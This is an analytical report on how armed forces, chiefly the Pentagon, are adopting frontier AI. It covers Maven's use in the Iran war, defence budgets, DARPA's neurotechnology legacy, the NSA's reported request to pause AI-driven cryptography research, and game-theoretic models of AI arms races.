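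Some of these people had little choice. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil is the service's mandated platform. One official requires staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office, partly to force them to learn. When the platform opened, DefenseScoop found that personnel had been told to use it in their daily work before the Pentagon had released comprehensive guides or formal training.

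That official and a second one spoke anonymously to Vincent for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The second warned against overselling the Pentagon's progress. With a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude at home, this official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, connect other software to the models or use them inside an email inbox.

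The CDAO, however, counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform and claims the platform has cut the time for many tasks from months to days. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of agent, or access may vary between offices. The CDAO did not publish measurements of the time saved, and the official's comparison is one person's estimate.

Even with better models, armed forces would still need well-kept data. A model can't find a spare part, for example, if the depot hasn't kept its inventory up to date. Andrew Mapes, the deputy head of the AI office, said that none of its tools would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

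### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is much closer to combat. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage by image recognition. The current system, built by the data company Palantir, combines intelligence and data from many sources so that commanders can see them together, and it speeds up choosing and attacking targets. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

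Maven is a decision-support system, not a frontier model. It can use language models to work with text, but it also depends on image recognition and ordinary database software. Someone who opens Maven to check where a supply convoy is may not use a frontier model, so Maven's user count overstates how many people use one in military operations.

Maven switched to different commercial models during 2026. Michael told Vincent in September that Palantir's work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, and that the move was about 90 per cent complete across all classified systems. Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both, but he was a party to the dispute with Anthropic and gave no test results. He also said relying on one model had been a mistake, since any supplier can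 fall behind.

About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026. By September the number had passed 100,000, and a senior official linked the growth to the war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

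The figure shows the pace of the campaign, but not what AI added. Stanley did not say how many targets Maven found first, how many were rejected by people, or how often a strike hit the wrong thing. The United States also had many aircraft and missiles, without which faster software would have made little difference. His statement is reasonable evidence that Maven was widely used during the war, but weak evidence that it improved the choice of targets.

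Maven may greatly reduce the number of staff needed for targeting. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an American army corps using Maven in exercises had a targeting cell of about 20 people, compared with the more than 2,000 staff who did similar work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is rough, because an exercise is easier than an invasion and much else has changed since 2003, but even a much smaller reduction would explain why commanders want the system.

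In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme with its own long-term budget line by the end of September. The Pentagon is also extending AI to more sensitive administrative work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial in which AI helps to manage the classification of military secrets.

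A shortage of secure computing power limits how far the Pentagon can adopt frontier AI. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal. Stanley added that the Pentagon is "really good" at tactical uses of AI but has not yet connected its supply data well enough to prepare for a war lasting many months.

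### The "super intelligence" label

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order that tells executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) shows that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. A program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes could therefore count as SI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

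The new name, "super intelligence" (SI), does not mark a technical milestone or change existing regulations. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, but only Congress can put one into statute. Agencies have adopted the term unevenly, and some official pages use both the old and new terms. Readers of American defence documents from late 2026 therefore need to check which technology an "SI" programme uses.

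The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Stanley said the military had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Maven and the office's other programmes continue as before. The office had already lost some independence in August 2025, when the Pentagon made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) records.

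The organization published less about its leadership after the change of name. The CDAO website used to list the directors of Maven and of the department's main data platform, along with the deputies for warfare, intelligence, administration and policy. By late November the new site listed only Stanley and Mapes. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. An anonymous source said the previous director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post and several other senior jobs were vacant.

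The Pentagon may have given Congress the names privately, and agency websites often lose pages in a redesign. But Maven had helped choose targets in a war that year, and if a strike went wrong, journalists and the families of the dead would not know which official was responsible for the software.

### How much the Pentagon is spending

The American budget has no single line for military spending on frontier AI, so the clearest figures come from individual contracts. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. That year it also raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to more than $1 billion. These amounts are the most the government may spend, and actual payments can be much lower.

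Requests for drones and autonomy are far larger. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, more than 240 times as much. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this appears to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

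The request covers much more than AI models. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that almost all of it, $53.6 billion, would go to "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", which includes a great deal of hardware. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists an even larger category, $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy, which is also too broad to count as AI spending.

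The Pentagon may not get the money either. It put only $1 billion of the group's request in the regular budget and left the rest for a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called this a gamble, because the party in power could lose a chamber in the autumn elections. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that by June, senators who control spending doubted another such bill would pass.

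The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets aside $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the group. The $3 billion is a small fraction of the request but would be over 13 times what the group received in 2026.

### China, Britain, NATO and Israel

The evidence on Chinese military AI is better than the evidence on Chinese augmentation because procurement records exist. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of 2,857 AI-related contract notices issued by the Chinese army in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many newer private companies also won contracts. The notices show that the army is buying AI, but they exclude secret contracts and don't show whether the products work or whether any unit uses them.

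In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had found about a dozen Chinese army tenders from that year that mentioned models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a support vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself. The university and Norinco were describing their own work, and a tender shows only what a unit wants. But DeepSeek's models are free to download, so the army could use them without the company's cooperation, and a lack of contracts would not prove that it isn't using them.

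American allies have largely bought American systems. NATO acquired a version of Maven for its operational command in March 2025, after a procurement of only six months. In June the British government promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. In September it announced a partnership with Palantir, in which the military work could be worth up to £750 million over five years. This spending is evidence of commitment, but not of how many British officers use a frontier model or what they use it for.

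Israel has the longest public record of using commercial AI in a war. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, from internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Intelligence staff used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and could then check the results against Israel's own targeting systems. The growth started from a low base, and usage doesn't measure how many targets depended on the models. Still, a translation error in this work can affect whom an army attacks, even if no language model proposes a target.

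### Does capable AI make augmentation more or less useful?

Armed forces want augmentation and AI for the same reason, so progress in one changes the case for the other. If AI takes over a task, there is less need to improve the people who used to do it, but if it leaves people with fewer but harder decisions, improving how they make those decisions may become more valuable.

DARPA's 2017 training programme used nerve stimulation to help people learn foreign languages and intelligence analysis faster. Language models have since taken over part of this work. They translate and summarise documents, and the Pentagon can give them to a million people without fitting anyone with a nerve stimulator. Some linguists will still need to catch what a model misses, and troops will want speakers they can trust when a network fails. But training large numbers of linguists 30 per cent faster is now much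 less useful than it was.

Software also improves faster than implants. The Pentagon wants to replace its models within 30 days of a new release, while a better brain implant requires years of trials and another operation. A soldier with an implant from 2026 might be working in 2030 with AI that has changed many times. Zheng and Meister's estimate that human thought runs at about 10 bits per second also suggests that even an excellent implant would not make the soldier's own decisions much faster.

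The argument for combining augmentation with AI is that people have to supervise the software. When it proposes more than 300 targets a day, the people checking them need to stay alert through long, repetitive shifts, and an exhausted officer may simply approve whatever it proposes. A headset that detects lapses of attention could alert a commander to relieve that officer, or slow the software down. Stimulants might help after a night without sleep. Good shift schedules might achieve more than either of these modest forms of augmentation.

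A more ambitious version of this argument is that brain–computer interfaces will let people stay involved in decisions at machine speed. This has the same problem as the subconscious firing system in Koecke's example, which left the user no time to think. Even with a better connection to the brain, an armed force that wants human judgement still has to slow the machine down at the points where judgement matters.

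Spending so far favours AI heavily, although the available figures measure different things.

| Programme | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA neurotechnology grants, 1999 to about 2023 | More than $1 billion | Historians' estimate |
| DARPA's brain-reading headset (N3) | At least $125 million | Historians' estimate |
| Air Force study of Neurable's headsets | $1.2 million | Project funding |
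| Maven | More than $1 billion | Contract ceiling |
| Frontier models from four companies | Up to $800 million | Combined contract ceilings |
| Autonomous warfare group, 2026 | $225.9 million | Budget |
| Autonomous warfare group, 2027 | $54.6 billion | Request |

The maximum value of one AI contract is thus about equal to all the neurotechnology grants DARPA is thought to have made in 24 years, and much of that money went to medical research. The table leaves out secret programmes and cheap augmentations such as caffeine tablets, which hardly show up in a budget. It also doesn't show whether AI received more money because it was judged more useful or simply because it was ready to buy. Private companies had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, whereas nobody sells a headset that can do what DARPA wanted from N3.

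## Does military demand change the pace and direction of development?

Military demand speeds up a technology most when few private investors want to pay for it. Brain–computer interfaces attracted little private investment for decades, and several of today's implant companies grew out of research that DARPA funded. But companies spend far more on AI than armed forces do, so military money probably adds little to its overall pace. Governments can still influence AI's direction through contract terms, access to data and secrecy.

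### Does defence research money draw in private money?

When a government pays for research, companies may add their own money to build on it, which economists call crowding in. Or they may let the state pay for work they would have done anyway, which is called crowding out. The two are hard to tell apart because governments tend to fund promising industries, which would have attracted private money regardless.

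Defence budgets offer a way round this problem, since they often change for military and political reasons. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) covers industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. The researchers used changes in national defence research spending to predict how much government money each industry would get, then tested whether companies' own research spending changed in response.

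On average, a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent rise in privately funded research. Employment of researchers also rose, so the money did not just push up salaries. This estimate depends on the assumption that ministers do not raise defence research budgets because the industries that benefit have become more promising. That is plausible when budgets rise because of a war, but less so when ministers are excited about a new technology, as many now are about AI.

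Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, examined a much larger shock. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent roughly half a billion dollars, at wartime prices, on projects such as radar and penicillin. Gross and Sampat used patents to identify the places and technologies that received most of this support, and compared their later growth with that of others. Those with the most support produced more inventions, high-tech start-ups and jobs than the others until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies the office had funded.

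This is the best evidence that military money can change the direction of development for decades. Gross and Sampat think the effect lasted mainly because inventive firms and people attract others to the same place. But few peacetime programmes make up a large enough share of a country's research to have a similar effect.

### Future orders and contract terms

A research contract is often worth less to a company than the orders that may follow. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of US government contracts to publicly traded companies. Because firms that do well at the research stage often receive production contracts without competition, companies invest more in their own scientific research to improve their chances. An earlier version, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, found that this effect had weakened as the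 government increasingly awarded research and production contracts separately.

Few companies share in the largest gains. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 7.5 per cent of firms received any contract in the top quarter by value. Only large firms, or firms that could also make the product, benefited from later orders, and only when the government awarded those orders without competition. A small laboratory that cannot manufacture its invention therefore has less reason to invest in the hope of a military order.

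The way a ministry words its request also matters. The US Air Force used to ask small businesses for narrowly specified inventions, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the service might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Opening up Military Innovation*, using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant.

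Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those ranked above a cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. The table shows how much an open award raised a firm's chances of later success.

| Later outcome | Increase in probability | Increase relative to the sample average |
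|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the grant programme | 11.4 percentage points | 69% |
| Venture capital investment | 12 percentage points | 178% |
| Patent | 8.9 percentage points | 79% |
| Highly original patent | 7 percentage points | 194% |

Awards for specified topics raised none of these and only made firms more likely to win another grant of the same kind, which suggests that some companies come to depend on grants. The open competition attracted younger firms, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Openness also helped firms that had previously applied for specified topics, and winners produced more patents when a specified topic was worded more loosely.

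Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Pentagon, but the comparison would have been difficult to rig because the evaluators did not control the cutoff. The findings come from small businesses and may not apply to a company that trains frontier models. They do suggest that a military gets more new technology by adapting what firms are already developing for civilian customers than by specifying a product.

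Such awards can also turn a start-up into an arms supplier. Anduril, which makes military drones and software, won its first government contract through an open award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command.

AI companies seem to want similar flexibility. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) draws on a survey of and interviews with business leaders at AI firms. These leaders found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules, and preferred quick, negotiated contracts that let them revise a product as they went. The firms that took part may be friendlier to the Pentagon than the rest, and the study predates most current contracts with frontier AI companies.

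### Data, test sites and skilled people

Armed forces and police hold data that companies cannot collect themselves. The clearest evidence of its value comes from Chinese policing. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied facial-recognition companies that won contracts with public security agencies. Contracts with agencies that had a lot of surveillance video led companies to write substantially more commercial software than contracts with agencies that had little, because the companies could reuse what they had learned. A military contract might have the same effect, though rules on classified data would often prevent the reuse.

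Ukraine offers companies combat data and a place to test weapons. In July 2025 its defence technology agency, Brave1, invited foreign manufacturers to test weapons at the front, and in January 2026 the defence minister said allies would be able to train AI models on Ukrainian combat data. Battle footage could greatly improve software that recognises vehicles or steers a drone through jamming. It would help a general-purpose language model much less, because such models learn mostly from text and computer code.

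Skilled researchers are harder to supply than funding. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that US government research spending had raised the salaries of scientists and engineers, so part of the money paid for the same work at a higher price. Moretti and colleagues found a real increase in research jobs, but frontier AI may be closer to Goolsbee's case because few people can train the best models and companies already compete fiercely for them. US security clearances also normally require citizenship, which excludes many researchers in US laboratories from classified work.

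### From DARPA to the implant companies

The effect of military funding is much easier to see in neurotechnology, because people often moved from a DARPA project to a company. US law also requires a university's patent to declare any federal support for the invention. The university may own and license the invention, but the government may use it without paying royalties.

| Company | Technology | Connection with DARPA |
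|---|---|---|
| Synchron | Electrodes on a stent in a blood vessel | DARPA helped to fund the University of Melbourne team that developed the device |
| Paradromics | Dense electrode arrays in the cortex | DARPA awarded the company a contract worth up to $18 million in 2017 |
| Neuralink | Flexible threads that a robot inserts into the brain | Two founders, Philip Sabes and Timothy Hanson, had worked on a similar "sewing machine" with DARPA funding at the University of California |
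| Iota Biosciences | Tiny implants powered by ultrasound | The founders, Jose Carmena and Michel Maharbiz, had developed the idea at Berkeley with DARPA funding |

Dongjin Seo, another founder of Neuralink, had worked on the ultrasonic implants at Berkeley. DARPA's managers also took its ideas into industry. Regina Dugan, who directed DARPA from 2009 to 2012, later led the Facebook division that in 2017 announced a project to let people type by thought without surgery. Facebook stopped developing the project's headset in 2021.

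These careers show where the companies' ideas came from, but not what would have happened without DARPA. The US National Institutes of Health had funded neural prostheses since the 1970s, and civilian grants supported the electrode array used in the first BrainGate trials. Academics would probably have reached many of the same results later. The claim that DARPA influenced the direction of development is easier to defend. The programme that funded Paradromics aimed to record from a million neurons at once, when implants typically recorded from a few hundred at most, and the company still argues for implants on the basis of high data rates.

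The companies then turned to patients. Regulators are far more likely to allow brain surgery for a paralysed person than for a healthy soldier, and health insurers can pay for a medical device. Private investors have since taken over much of the funding. Neuralink raised $650 million in one funding round in June 2025, more than half of what Codon estimates DARPA spent on neurotechnology grants over 24 years. Armed forces will therefore have less influence over the next generation of implants, unless they pay for uses that hospitals don't need.

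### Why the same money matters less in AI

AI also once depended on military funding. Apple's assistant Siri, for example, came out of a DARPA programme at the research institute SRI. But in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and companies have paid for nearly all the large models since. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024. That year the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI, less than 2 per cent as much. Its later requests for autonomy are far larger, but they include a lot of hardware.

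The calculation below assumes that the estimate by Moretti and colleagues applies to both fields. At the midpoint of their range, a 10 per cent rise in government funding goes with a 5.5 per cent rise in private research, an elasticity of 0.55. The neurotechnology amounts are invented for illustration. The AI amounts are the two just given, although they measure investment in companies rather than research spending.

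| | Neurotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government funding | $100 million | $1.8 billion |
| Private funding | $600 million | $109 billion |
| A 10% rise in government funding | $10 million | $180 million |
| Predicted rise in private funding (5.5%) | $33 million | $6 billion |
| Private dollars per extra government dollar | 3.30 | 33 |

The result for AI is not credible. An extra $180 million from the Pentagon would not persuade investors to put in another $6 billion, because most of them expect to profit from sales to businesses and consumers. The calculation assumes that a given percentage rise in government funding always produces the same percentage rise in private funding, so the smaller the government's share of a field, the more private money each government dollar appears to attract. If an extra dollar attracted $3.30 in AI too, private funding would rise by about $590 million,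 or about 0.5 per cent.

The neurotechnology result is more believable but still doubtful. Moretti and colleagues estimated an average across whole industries, which may not apply to a field with so few companies that a few wealthy founders and investors can transform its finances. Clinical trials also take years, so extra money might not produce results much sooner. In AI, shortages of chips, electricity and experienced researchers could also limit how much extra money speeds up development.

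### How military customers change AI products

Even a customer too small to change the pace of a technology can change a product. In June 2025 Anthropic released versions of its Claude models for American national security agencies. The company said these models refused less often when working with classified information and better understood intelligence and defence documents. Analysts need such changes because an ordinary model may refuse to discuss a secret report. But the changes also alter a safeguard, and outsiders cannot test models that run only on classified networks.

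Companies have loosened their general rules as well. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but still banned using its services to develop weapons. That November, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

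Money alone does not explain these decisions well. OpenAI changed its policy 17 months before it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Executives may have expected larger orders or wanted the government's goodwill, and some said that democracies should lead in military AI. The Pentagon's January 2026 demand for "any lawful use" is a clearer case of a customer changing the terms, because suppliers that refused risked losing the work.

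### The request to pause cryptography research

Security agencies can also try to slow a line of research. An important recent case involves the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

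Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI later made more sensitive discoveries. While testing unreleased models, they independently found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used internet encryption. Both companies told the government. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause such research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

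The companies answered two days later in a joint statement that did not mention a request or announce a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for resisting quantum computers. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

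VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, wrote that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December. The agency may have asked for limits on one narrow subject without regarding that as slowing AI. Two news organisations reported a request, so officials probably asked for something of the kind, but its exact terms remain unknown.

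The companies' silence about their methods does not prove that the NSA was directing them either, because security researchers often delay publication until users can protect themselves. The NSA's motives could be mixed, since it might exploit a weakness abroad that it wants to fix at home. But the government publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, which would eventually make the weaknesses useless. This suggests that defence was a large part of the aim. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move by several years, to the first half of 2027. The same concern therefore restricted research on attacks and sped up work on protection.

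VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of this, but he does not name the models, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delays were justified.

History gives reasons both for and against secrecy. During the Second World War, the US government ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret. Daniel Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also held back inventions that might have built on it. By the early 1970s, British codebreakers had worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets. American academics discovered the same principles independently within a few years, while the British work stayed secret until 1997. Secrecy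 may allow time to replace a weak system, but rivals with similar AI models could use that time to find the same weakness.

### The case for defence funding

Supporters of military research can point to many public benefits. The internet grew out of ARPANET, and the US Naval Research Laboratory developed the method behind Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault-tree analysis in the early 1960s while studying how the Minuteman missile might launch by accident. The method starts with a disaster and works backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it. Engineers now use it in nuclear power and aviation. DARPA's neurotechnology programmes helped produce better prosthetic arms and implants for paralysed patients.

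Some recent military work on AI also makes civilian software safer. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, and finalists released their systems for anyone to use. A company that sells chatbots has less reason than DARPA to pay for repairs to code that everyone shares.

These examples show that defence funding can serve the public, but not that it does so better than civilian funding. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines the effects of significant changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. It estimates that non-defence research returned 140 to 210 per cent by raising business productivity. An earlier version found that defence research had no significant effect on productivity, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2024).

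That is consistent with the finding that defence money attracts private research, since the wider economy may take a long time to benefit. The Cobb County Courier's *Federal R&D funding boosts productivity for the whole economy*, a first-person account of the same work, explains that the Pentagon spends much more on developing weapons than on basic science, and initially keeps much of its research secret. Any gains might therefore arrive after the 15 years that the economists studied. Productivity also does not measure security, which is the main thing a defence ministry is trying to buy.

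ARPANET and DARPA's software competition avoided much of this delay because outsiders could use the results. A secret military model would not spread its benefits in the same way, even if it cost as much to build. But civilian agencies might never have received the money. Congress has often been more willing to pay for research when it is justified as defence, and a smaller civilian programme might have started the internet later.

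## Does military adoption start an arms race?

Military adoption of AI looks more like competitive modernisation than a strict arms race, in which each side arms because the other does. American officials describe AI as a race, but there is little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and companies would be improving their models quickly even if no army bought them. The more immediate danger is that governments and companies accept less safety because they fear falling behind. Augmentation creates much less of this pressure because its gains are small and slow, and rivals have time to copy them.

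### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a country wants to protect its bases, so it buys software that finds missile launchers in satellite images. Its neighbour realises that the software could also guide a surprise attack on the neighbour's launchers, so it builds more launchers and buys similar software. Neither country wanted a war, but both have spent money and neither is safer.

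The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and rivals cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI makes it very hard to tell them apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders to repair them and attackers to exploit them. Satellites can count a rival's bombers but can't show which AI model its planners use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win.

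It is less clear that AI makes attack easier. Some analysts fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate. James Fearon, another political scientist, replies that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligent attacker. But a government that merely suspects its nuclear forces are vulnerable may be quicker to fire in a crisis.

### Race or separate modernisation?

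A state is in an arms race if it would have bought less had its rival bought less. Before 1914, Britain took Germany's building programme into account when planning its battleships, and Germany watched Britain's programme. Rivals can also buy the same equipment at the same time without racing. Two armies that both replace paper maps with tablets, for example, may just be responding to the same invention.

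Military AI only partly meets this test. Hegseth calls it a race, and the Pentagon's latest request for autonomous warfare goes far beyond normal growth. But the war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones can do, which gave the Pentagon a reason to spend more whatever China did. Procurement notices show that China's army is buying AI too, but not whether American purchases prompted it. In 2021 the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race, partly because armed forces spent too little on it. If Congress grants the Pentagon's request, that argument will be weaker. Scharre also warned that competition could lead armed forces to cut corners on safety, a risk that Hegseth accepted in his January 2026 memorandum.

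The evidence of a race to superintelligence is weaker still. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. They also find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. However, China could be racing in secret. American secrecy has also probably increased since they wrote in October 2026, given reports that the NSA asked companies to pause cryptography research.

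A mistaken belief in a race can also start one. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then expanded its own force. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of an AI race could push China into one in the same way.

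### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of how competition can make developers careless. It works as follows:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
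- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

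The maximum capability, *µ*, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them. When *µ* is larger, the weakest possible team stays behind the strongest even under those conditions.

Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and full enmity both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. A win is worth 0.8, the chance that the AI works, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival reasons the same way.

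The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where the gain from a further cut would equal the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, as it would with complete safety, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

Lower enmity changes the result completely. At *e* = 0.5, defeat by a safe rival is worth 0.5, so winning matters only half as much. Starting from complete safety, a cut of 0.01 gains 0.005 and costs 0.005, and neither team has a reason to make it. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = *µ* / (*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

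| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full enmity, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Adding teams then makes a strong winner more likely, and strong teams take fewer risks.

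More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. The strongest possible team therefore chooses 0.5, as it would if it did not know its capability, and every weaker team chooses less. When capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the teams. If the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 and the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.3, the weaker team could overtake it by dropping just below 0.1, which would give it a small chance of success instead of certain failure. To prevent that, the stronger team cuts its safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 per cent.

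### Where states differ from the model

The model has a single winner, but armed forces adopt AI piece by piece, and a good logistics system is still useful to the second army that gets one. Even a lead in superintelligence might not last, since rivals could steal the technology. Armed forces also have reason to want reliable software, since a targeting system that makes mistakes can kill their own troops. This should reduce the pressure to skimp on everyday testing, but it helps less with rare and catastrophic failures, which may not appear until long after a system enters service.

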